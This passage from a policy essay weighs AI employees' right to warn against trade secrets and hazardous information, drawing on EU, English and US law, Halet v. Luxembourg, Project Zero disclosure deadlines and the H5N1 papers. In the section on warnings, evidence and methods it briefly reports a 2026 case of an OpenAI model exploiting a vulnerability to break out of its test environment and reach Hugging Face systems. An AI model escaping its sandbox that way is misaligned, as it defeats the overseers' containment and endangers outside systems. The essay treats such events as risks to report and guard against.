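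The public also has some interest in deterring leaks. Legislators reasoned in the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) that companies invest less in research when others can take away the rewards of being first.

A dishonest employee might also abuse the principle. Someone passed over for promotion could publish a training method and claim to be worried about safety. The company would struggle to disprove that claim, since almost any method that makes a model more capable could also make it more dangerous.

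This worry about bad faith is the weaker part of the objection. A rival or a spy usually wants a secret for himself, whereas publication gives it to everyone. An employee who sells a secret privately hasn't shared it with the public, so the fourth principle would not protect him. Among people acting in bad faith, the principle would mainly help someone who wanted to hurt the company more than he wanted to make money. If the company had an adequate process, he would also have to report his supposed concern there first, which would alert the company.

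### Confidential facts and trade secrets

The objection applies only when a disclosure contains something competitors could use. The EU definition of a trade secret, which XpertHR's *Trade Secrets Directive implemented* summarises, requires the information to have commercial value because it is secret, and a company's confidential information meets that requirement to very different degrees:

| Information | Use to a competitor | Trade secret? |
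|---|---|---|
| A manager cancelled a safety test | None | Probably not |
| Staff told the chief executive that they needed more time for testing | Very little | Probably not |
| An unreleased model scored highly on a test of dangerous abilities | Some, because it shows what is possible and what the company may soon launch | Possibly |
| The method that made the model's reasoning more powerful and impossible to read | A great deal | Yes |
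| The model's weights | A great deal, because a competitor could run the model itself | Yes |

Much of what AI company insiders have told journalists belongs near the top of this table. Competitors gained no technical advantage from learning about OpenAI's shortened safety evaluations or Meta's rules on chatbots' conversations with children.

A company's lawyers might still call the cancelled test a trade secret. Under the preamble to the Trade Secrets Directive, information has commercial value if, for example, its disclosure is likely to harm the holder's "business or financial interests". News of a cancelled test could do that by driving customers away. But the harm would come from the company's conduct. Under the preamble, the company should also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and hiding a broken safety promise from customers is unlikely to count as one.

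### Trade secrets in EU law

Under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, a company can ask a court to stop a disclosure or award damages, but Article 5 lists cases in which the court must dismiss the claim. One is when the person was exercising the right to freedom of expression. Another is when the person revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. The text lists misconduct separately from illegal activity, so this exception can apply even if the company broke no law. Article 5 also doesn't require the person to have told anyone else first.

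Parliament and industry disagreed about this exception. Abazi (2016) recounts that the European Commission's original proposal paid little attention to whistleblowers and that the European Parliament pushed for better exceptions. German employers' federations complained in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the result protected informants too strongly. The Greens/EFA group in Parliament thought the protection was too weak, because whistleblowers would have to prove they had acted in the public interest and the exceptions would not automatically apply to national criminal law.

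The Whistleblowing Directive, which came three years later, is more generous to people who meet its conditions. Under its preamble, a company that sues a whistleblower for revealing a trade secret should have to prove that she did not meet them (European Union, 2019). The Directive also treats a qualifying disclosure as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive, so the two laws do not conflict. It protects the company's secrets at an earlier stage too, by forbidding authorities that receive a trade secret in a report to use or disclose it beyond what they need for proper follow-up.

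Article 5 remains useful to someone whose concern falls outside the subjects the Whistleblowing Directive covers. It is less clear whether it would help someone whose concern the Directive does cover but who went to the press without meeting the conditions in the Directive's Article 15. Even if Article 5 defeated the company's trade secret claim against her, she could still lose her job, because it does not deal with dismissal.

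### The public-interest defence in English law

Under English law, a company whose information does not meet the statutory definition of a trade secret may still be able to sue for breach of confidence, as CMS explains. An engineer who revealed a cancelled test could therefore face a claim even if the information had no commercial value. Britain implemented the Trade Secrets Directive through regulations in 2018. In the first case on those regulations, the judge assumed that they had left the older English rules on confidence unchanged, according to IISTL's *Inauspicious start for the UK Trade Secrets Regulations at IPEC* (2020).

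One of those older rules is a defence for disclosures in the public interest. It owes much to a 1984 case about the Lion Intoximeter 3000, an electronic breathalyser that police used to test drivers. According to ICLR's *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, employees of the manufacturer took internal memoranda about how the device worked and offered them to a newspaper. The company sought an injunction to stop publication.

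In *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, the Court of Appeal refused to keep the memoranda from the public. The judges accepted that the information was confidential, that the employees had taken it unlawfully, and that nobody had proved that the device had caused a wrongful conviction. But drivers risked conviction on the device's evidence, and the public had a strong interest in knowing whether it was reliable. Lord Justice Griffiths saw no good reason to limit the defence to cases in which the company had done something seriously wrong.

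The case is encouraging for AI employees, because many of them know only that a system might be dangerous. An engineer who reveals an unfinished safety test is in much the same position as the breathalyser employees, who could show that the device might be unreliable but not that it had put an innocent person in prison. Bird & Bird's *Breach of confidence public interest defence* reports that the High Court has since held that the defence is available even to someone who accessed the information unlawfully.

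The defence requires a court to compare the value of publication with that of confidentiality. The memoranda were useful to the public because they described the device's faults. An engineer who published a training method that readers didn't need would have a much weaker defence. The defence protects her only from the company's claim for breach of confidence, so she would still need Part IVA to challenge a dismissal.

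### Immunity and criminal liability in the United States

The immunity rules in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, now part of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, protect people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They also cover disclosures in court documents filed under seal, and they apply to contractors and consultants as well as employees.

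Recent case law applies the immunity to claims under state as well as federal trade secret law, according to Wallerstein and Stabile in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*. *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Grimes, 2018) describes the first case in which someone received this immunity. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer accused her of giving its trade secrets to her lawyer. A federal court in Pennsylvania granted her immunity in 2018.

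Suppose the engineer who discovered an unfinished safety test works in San Francisco and suspects that her company has broken California's SB 53. She can give the attorney general the complete test file, including the technical methods, without being liable under trade secret law. She has no such immunity if she gives the file to a reporter. If she thinks the model is dangerous but doesn't suspect that anyone has broken a law, the immunity doesn't cover her report to the attorney general either. If the company sued her over that report, she would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation that SB 53 forbids.

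Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff. A company cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees from an employee it failed to tell.

An employee who publishes a trade secret might also face prosecution. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the accused intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and that he intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A researcher who warns the public will usually know that she is hurting her employer, but she isn't trying to enrich a competitor, as someone who sells a training method to a rival is. These requirements therefore distinguish sincere whistleblowers from thieves fairly well, though a frightened employee may not want to rely on them in court.

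Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. The accused need only have known that the act would benefit a foreign government or its agents. If a researcher posted a frontier training method online, a prosecutor might argue that she must have known foreign state laboratories would use it. That argument would stretch an espionage law, but the risk of facing it gives her another reason to leave the method out.

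The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that prosecutors can often also charge people accused of stealing trade secrets under federal laws on computer fraud, stolen property and wire fraud.

### The six criteria of the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights has developed the most detailed method for weighing a company's secrets against the public's interest in them. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU member state but not the United States. It rules on whether a state has violated the freedom of expression protected by Article 10 of the Convention, for example by convicting a whistleblower. A state sometimes also has to protect employees' freedom of expression against private employers.

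The court set out its criteria in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about an official who lost his job for giving a newspaper letters that suggested politicians had put pressure on prosecutors. It refined them in the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023):

1. *Other channels.* Employees should normally tell a superior or a competent authority first. They may go outside if the internal channel does not work, if they are likely to suffer retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business.
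2. *Authenticity.* They must check the information as far as circumstances allow, but keep their protection if it later proves wrong.
3. *Good faith.* A personal grievance or the hope of making money counts against them.
4. *Public interest.* This is strongest for illegal conduct, weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weakest for matters that merely cause public controversy.
5. *Harm.* The court originally considered harm to the employer. Since *Halet* it has considered every harmful effect, including effects on customers and on the public.
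6. *Severity of the penalty.* The court considers how a punishment affects the whistleblower and whether it would frighten others into silence.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the court reaches its decision after considering them all.

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting and consultancy firm that obtained favourable tax arrangements for multinational companies. In 2012 a French television programme revealed some of these arrangements, using documents that another PwC employee had copied. Halet then contacted the journalist and gave him 16 more documents, 14 tax returns and two covering letters. Some appeared in a second programme in 2013, and journalists published all 16 online in 2014. The affair became known as LuxLeaks.

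PwC identified Halet and dismissed him. He signed a settlement that limited the company's claim to a symbolic one euro but let it register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. A criminal court gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine for offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. The appeal court kept only the fine. It accepted that he had acted in good faith and that the documents were genuine, but decided that the documents had added too little to the public debate to justify the damage to PwC.

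In February 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Halet by 12 votes to 5. It accepted that he could go straight to the media because the tax arrangements were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so asking his managers to stop them would have been pointless. The court also held that a disclosure need not reveal something essential and previously unknown. Further evidence can help an existing debate, and readers could understand a tax return more easily than the complicated arrangements behind it.

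### How the court weighed the harm

The judges thought the Luxembourg appeal court had made two mistakes in assessing the harm. It had said that PwC's losses outweighed the public interest without working out how large those losses were, and it had ignored the leak's effects on everyone else. PwC had a difficult year, but its turnover and workforce then grew, so the judges found no evidence of longer-term damage.

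The court weighed the damage the disclosure did to the reputations of PwC's customers, the public interest in preventing theft, and the value of professional secrecy, which lets clients trust their advisers. It concluded that the importance of the debate on corporate tax outweighed all of these together. It therefore found the conviction disproportionate, even though the fine was small, and ordered Luxembourg to pay Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

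Four of the dissenting judges agreed with most of the criteria but thought the court had defined the public interest too broadly. They objected in particular to protecting disclosures about matters that are neither illegal nor reprehensible but cause controversy, a category they considered too vague. Their concern is reasonable, since an employee can't easily predict what will cause controversy. But without this category, the public might never hear about a harmful practice that no law yet forbids, the situation that worried the right-to-warn signatories.

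*Halet* is only a partial guide to AI trade secrets. The tax returns were confidential and commercially sensitive, but a competitor could not have used them to copy PwC's business. A training method can be worth far more to a rival, and the company might be able to prove a large and permanent loss. The court also referred to controversy over how public authorities work, and the Luxembourg tax authorities were deeply involved in the tax arrangements. A lawful risk that a company takes with its own model may be harder to treat as that kind of controversy.

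### The engineer and her test summary

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples, who gave a reporter the test summary without its technical methods, works in Europe.

She tried the internal channel, and it did not work. The company could argue that she should also have told an authority, but the court does not require a fixed order. The summary is genuine, although she should have checked whether another team had finished the test. She has no grudge and asked for no money.

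The public interest in her information is strong if a law required the test, and somewhat weaker if the company had only promised it voluntarily. Even then, breaking a public safety promise looks reprehensible, and the danger is to people's lives. The company will be embarrassed and may lose customers, but competitors learn nothing they could use. Dismissing her would be a severe penalty, and suing her as well would make it worse. On these facts, the criteria clearly favour her.

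An employee who published confidential risk information would have a much weaker case if she included the company's technical methods. The company could show a real competitive loss, while the public would gain almost nothing from seeing them. But if the company had used a test method that could not detect the danger, disclosing part of that method would serve the public interest as well as harm the company. A court would have to decide which mattered more, and the answer might depend on how dangerous the model was.

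The researcher who objects to unreadable reasoning has the hardest case. *Halet* suggests that reporting internally first may be pointless if the method is legal and the company has decided to use it. But her disclosure would do the company serious harm, and the public interest in it might fall into the weakest category. She would do better to say that the company had made its models' reasoning impossible to check, without explaining how. Competitors would gain something from learning that this was possible and worthwhile, but they would still have to develop the method themselves.

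### Three narrower versions of the principle

A company could reduce the risk to its trade secrets by making a narrower promise. It might exclude all trade secrets, protect only what an employee needed to disclose, or require her to consult a reviewer before publishing. The table shows how four disclosures would be treated under each version, assuming the employee has already used an adequate process and it has failed.

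| Disclosure | Trade secrets excluded | Only necessary information | Prior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test summary without the methods | Protected | Protected | Protected if the reviewer approves |
| The summary with unrelated training code | Code not protected | Code not protected | The reviewer would remove the code |
| Part of a test method that could not detect the danger | Not protected if the method is a trade secret | Protected | Protected if the reviewer approves |
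| The full method behind the unreadable reasoning | Not protected | Protected only if a general description would not do | Probably not approved in full |

Excluding trade secrets from the fourth principle would give companies the most protection. It would almost eliminate the risk from the dishonest employee, who could no longer publish the training method and keep his job by claiming to be worried about safety. But it would also make the fourth principle almost redundant, because the third principle in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* already covers disclosures without trade secrets, under less strict conditions.

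The exclusion would also silence the engineer with the flawed test method, because the method itself is the evidence. Companies would have a reason to label more of their information a trade secret, and cautious employees would believe them, though adopting Saunders' narrow definition would make that labeling harder.

A necessity condition would suit the problem better. It would bar an employee from publishing source code to support a complaint about a missed deadline, but would let her disclose part of a secret method if nobody could understand the danger without it. A company could make the signatories' request to avoid unnecessary releases a rule by protecting only disclosures that an employee reasonably believed were necessary, as the Whistleblowing Directive does.

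This version would silence fewer people, but some who spoke up would say too little. An engineer who is unsure how much she may disclose might leave out the document that proves her claim, and the company could then deny it. Judging whether a disclosure was necessary by what she reasonably believed, rather than by what a court later thinks, would give her some room for error.

A test of necessity alone also ignores how serious the danger is. Suppose an employee can explain a small bias in a hiring tool only by publishing the company's most valuable method. The disclosure would be necessary, but few people would think it worthwhile. A company could borrow from *Halet* and also require the danger to be serious enough to justify the harm from disclosure. This would prevent some people with minor concerns from publishing confidential details, but they could still describe the problem in general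 terms under the third principle.

Prior review is the only one of the three that could stop a mistake before competitors read about it, a considerable advantage when a company cannot make a leaked secret confidential again. It would be especially useful against a dishonest employee, who would have to persuade someone else that the training method he wanted to disclose was evidence of a danger.

Much would depend on the reviewer. A lawyer could tell the engineer which pages carried the most legal risk, and US law would give her immunity for showing him a trade secret if she was reporting a suspected violation of law. But he might not understand the test, and would probably advise a nervous client to say nothing. A dishonest employee might find a more accommodating lawyer, and a junior engineer might not be able to afford one.

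An independent body with technical staff would be a better judge of what readers need to know. The company would have to give employees written permission to share trade secrets with this body, because the immunity under American law does not cover disclosures to a private organisation.

A reviewer with power over the whole disclosure could also suppress a justified warning. The company could avoid this by letting the reviewer remove technical details but not block the warning. The reviewer could then tell the researcher to leave out the method behind the unreadable reasoning, but could not stop her from saying that staff could no longer check that reasoning. In an emergency, or if the reviewer missed a short deadline, the company could fall back on the necessity condition, so that a slow review would not keep employees quiet.

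## The objection that hazardous information would leak

In his objections to the fourth principle, which Zvi reproduced, Joshua Achiam warned that well-intentioned disclosures from AI companies "can be outright dangerous". Suppose an employee gives a newspaper a model's answers to prove that the model can help someone make a pathogen. If the newspaper prints them, anyone who wants to make the pathogen can read them.

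The company usually loses the most when a trade secret leaks, and a court can decide that the public's interest in knowing about a danger outweighs that loss. Leaked hazardous information harms the public, so the public interest can be a reason to keep it secret. Although a company can give up its own claim to a trade secret, it cannot accept this harm on the public's behalf.

Rules that protect trade secrets would not reliably prevent leaks of hazardous information. A list of questions that get past a model's safeguards may be very useful to a criminal even if it is worthless to a competitor. Requiring that disclosure be necessary would not be enough either, because the most convincing proof of a danger may also be the most dangerous thing to publish. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily,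 but it sets no separate limit on hazardous content.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition includes a review that spoils the ending of a film. This section uses "hazardous information" more narrowly, to mean information that could help someone cause serious harm.

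Bostrom distinguished several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a skilled person may be able to work out the details. Showing that something is possible, as the first atomic bomb did, can help others to repeat it. Drawing attention to an especially dangerous possibility creates an attention hazard even if the facts are already public, because an attacker no longer has to search for it.

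An AI company's hazardous information includes security weaknesses, which could help a thief steal a model, and the model's weights, which would let the thief run it without the company's safeguards. It also includes the results of tests for biological or cyber misuse. A test score is much less dangerous than the questions and answers behind it, but criminals can still learn from a very high score which model to try.

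### The warning, the evidence and the method

A disclosure about such a danger can include a warning that the risk exists, the evidence for it, and the method someone could use to do harm.

| Subject | Warning | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | A thief could steal the company's best model | A memo in which managers postpone the repairs | Which system is weak and how to get into it |
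| Biological misuse | The model gives dangerous help | The score, the company's own limit and the date of release | The testers' questions and the model's answers |
| Cyber misuse | The model can break into well-defended systems | The number and severity of the flaws it found | The flaws themselves and the code that exploits them |
| Release of weights | The company plans to publish a model it considers dangerous | The internal risk assessment | The weights |

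Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which all three layers would have mattered. In 2026, an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. They imagine that an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

If she had gone to the press instead, she could have warned that the test environment was insecure and shown that managers had ignored a report about it. Readers would not have needed to know what the vulnerability was, though the people who maintained the affected software would have needed to know in order to fix it.

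Evidence of a risk is sometimes hard to separate from the hazardous information itself. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen is excellent proof of the risk, but it also contains the instructions. An expert who has read the transcript could describe how serious it is, though readers would then have to trust the expert.

### Whether a warning is enough

An employee who publishes only a warning gives criminals little help, but the company can easily reply that she misunderstood and that it cannot explain why for security reasons. This reply is most effective when the warning is vague and concerns a model that nobody outside the company can use.

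A warning without proof can still work if someone can check it. Outside researchers can test a model that is on sale, a regulator may be able to demand the company's records, and the independent organisation that Saunders proposed could vouch for the evidence.

Adding evidence makes it riskier for the company to deny the claim, because a specific claim about an unfinished test is either true or false. A large developer in California that falsely denied such a claim could break SB 53's rule against misleading statements about safety. The leak that led Meta to revise its rules on chatbots' conversations with children contained no method for causing harm.

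The warning and the evidence are not enough when people disagree about the method itself. Suppose a company admits that users once got past its safeguards but says their technique no longer works. Only someone who tests the technique can settle the question, and that person should be an expert who receives it in confidence.

Even a warning without details can create an attention hazard, because criminals may learn from it which model to use. How much this matters depends largely on whether the company can respond. It can quickly restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

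### The engineer's test summary

The engineer who gave a reporter the summary of her company's unfinished dangerous-capability test disclosed the warning and the evidence but removed the technical methods, which posed most of the hazard. If the summary shows only that the company did not finish the test, criminals learn almost nothing about what the model can do.

She should be more careful if the finished part of the test produced alarming results. Readers need to know that the model exceeded the company's own limit and that the company released it anyway, but not which step in making a pathogen it helped with or what the testers asked. She could give those details to a regulator and, if the model is still available, give the company a few days to restrict it before the article appears.

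The company might then call her account unproven. She could let the reporter show the complete file to a biosecurity expert, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. It would be safer to send the file to a regulator and tell the reporter that she has done so. The company would then know that an official could check its denial.

Even if she were concerned that the test could not detect the danger, she could say that the testers asked only about textbook material, without listing the harder questions they should have asked.

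A whistleblower might also misjudge what is dangerous. A software engineer may see nothing wrong with a detail that a virologist would remove at once. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, since it takes only one person with access to make this mistake, and nobody can withdraw the information afterwards.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have a similar problem when they find a flaw in another company's software. Users need to know about the flaw, but attackers could exploit the details before the company fixes it. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately and sets a date for publication.

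Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, leaves the fix to the software company but sets a 90-day deadline. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise the team publishes the details at the deadline, so the company cannot keep the flaw secret by doing nothing (Google Project Zero, 2019).

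In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also publishes a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It gives the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, listed flaws in Apple's software that the team had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

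Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they can be slow to pass on a fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). An early notice tells attackers which product to examine, though Willis expected it to give them no material help.

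Coordinated disclosure suits an AI company's security weaknesses because many are ordinary software flaws that the company can fix. Google DeepMind already takes part in the trial through Big Sleep, its joint project with Project Zero. A company willing to tell the public about unfixed flaws in other companies' products would find it awkward to argue that any early warning about its own is irresponsible.

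Publishing the details after a deadline suits dangerous capabilities less well than software flaws. Once the details of a software flaw are public, users can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the product. Publishing a way to get dangerous biological help from a model would mainly help criminals. For these dangers, an AI company could adopt the deadline but allow its employees to publish only the warning and the evidence once the deadline passes. The company would still have a reason to act, since the evidence would embarrass it.

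An employee would also need more protection than Google's Project Zero researchers do. Apple cannot fire them, and they have not normally promised to keep Apple's secrets.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams of scientists provoked a dispute over hazardous information by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

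US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, to review the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Its 25 voting members had expertise in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing (*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*). In December 2011 they voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*).

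The board wanted the journals to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the experiments, in effect separating the warning from the method. Authorised researchers would have received everything, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September, so the idea that the virus could spread this way was public before the board finished its review.

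The plan collapsed within months. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The following month the board reversed its position, unanimously supporting full publication of a revised version of one paper and supporting publication of the other by 12 votes to 6.

The board had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a further reason from Ken Berns, a board member, who said there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them and no agency willing to take on the job.

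The board could only advise, so it could not have stopped the journals from publishing. The same limit would be a serious weakness in a panel for AI whistleblowers. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish and the board urged restraint, but an AI company that receives a warning from its own employee may prefer to say nothing, and a panel that could only advise the company in private would not help that employee.

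An AI panel would still be useful, because its members could judge material that a reporter or a court might not understand. It would also need a secure way to send the method to people who could use it to protect against harm, such as other developers whose models have the same weakness.

The US government later began reviewing risky virus research before deciding whether to fund it. Epstein points out that even the 2024 version of these rules covers only government-funded research. A similar rule for AI would miss most frontier models, since private companies pay for them.

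### Classified information

Governments classify some information in advance as too dangerous to publish, and a whistleblower who gives it to the press usually loses legal protection even if she is right about the danger. Robert MacLean, the air marshal who told a reporter about cancelled missions, won his case because neither a statute nor an executive order had made his information secret.

A whistleblower with classified evidence can still take it to certain officials. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee of a US intelligence agency can report an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee can approach the committees herself, following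 instructions on how to do so securely, but the Act does not give her a right to go to the press.

In 2019, an inspector general found that a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible, but the acting director of national intelligence missed a deadline of this kind for sending it to Congress. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees received it about two weeks later, after newspapers had reported its subject. The warning mattered because it came from an official whose job was to judge such complaints, and because Congress could demand the complaint itself.

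An AI company could copy the secure recipients and short deadlines. But it should not classify its own information, because it would be tempted to restrict anything embarrassing. An outside body could define a short list of forbidden content, such as model weights, unfixed security flaws, working techniques for getting past safeguards, and technical help with weapons.

### When secrecy is more dangerous

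Bostrom warned that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can convince an enemy of its value. He also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets often owe their power to that access. This gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger of publication.

Secrecy at an AI company can also let a problem continue because nobody outside knows about it. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering a security weakness by themselves. Suppose also that a public warning makes them search harder, raising that monthly chance to 8%, and that publishing the method gives them a 30% chance of exploiting the weakness before the company can fix it.

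| What the employee does | What the company does | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing in public | Leaves the weakness for a year | 46% |
| Publishes the method | Fixes the weakness within a week | 30% |
| Publishes only a warning | Fixes the weakness in two months | 15% |
| Publishes only a warning | Leaves the weakness for a year | 63% |

These figures are invented, but they show that silence can be worse than publishing everything, and that a warning can make matters worse if the company ignores it. An employee should therefore consider whether her warning is likely to lead to action, and include enough evidence to make it hard to ignore.

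The danger of secrecy is a strong reason to tell someone who can fix the problem, but a much weaker reason to publish the method of exploiting it, especially when nobody can fix it. For example, once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, instructions for misusing the model will remain useful to criminals for as long as copies exist.

### What a safeguard would need

An employee whose evidence contains hazardous information needs a recipient that can understand it and that she can legally share it with. The recipient should be independent of the company and able to store the material securely, since a collection of AI companies' worst weaknesses would attract spies. It should also have to respond by a fixed deadline, with a shorter one for emergencies.

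If the recipient agrees that the danger is real, it needs the power to make the company act, or at least to warn the public. If the recipient misses its deadline, the employee should be free to publish the warning and the evidence, but not the method. Withholding the method has a real drawback, because some employees would be unable to prove their case to the public without it.

The European Union's AI Office meets several of these conditions. According to the law journal eucrim, it accepts anonymous reports and has promised to encrypt reports and restrict internal access to them. But the European Commission set up the reporting tool for breaches of the AI Act, so it may not cover a danger that breaks no rule. The Office also usually aims to give feedback within three months, which is too long for a weakness that attackers could find tomorrow.

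Britain's AI Security Institute has relevant expertise but no regulatory powers. In the United States, federal safeguards are still largely voluntary, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028. California's attorney general can receive reports under SB 53, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

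Anthropic has proposed a federal system with a much shorter deadline. Under its draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

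Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Even in the bill's original form, the 72-hour deadline would apply to an evaluator's report to the government. An employee would also need a deadline for the government to answer her.

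A company could provide part of this safeguard without a new law. It could choose an independent body with suitable experts and secure systems, give its staff written permission to send hazardous evidence there, and agree in advance on what they may publish if that body does not respond.
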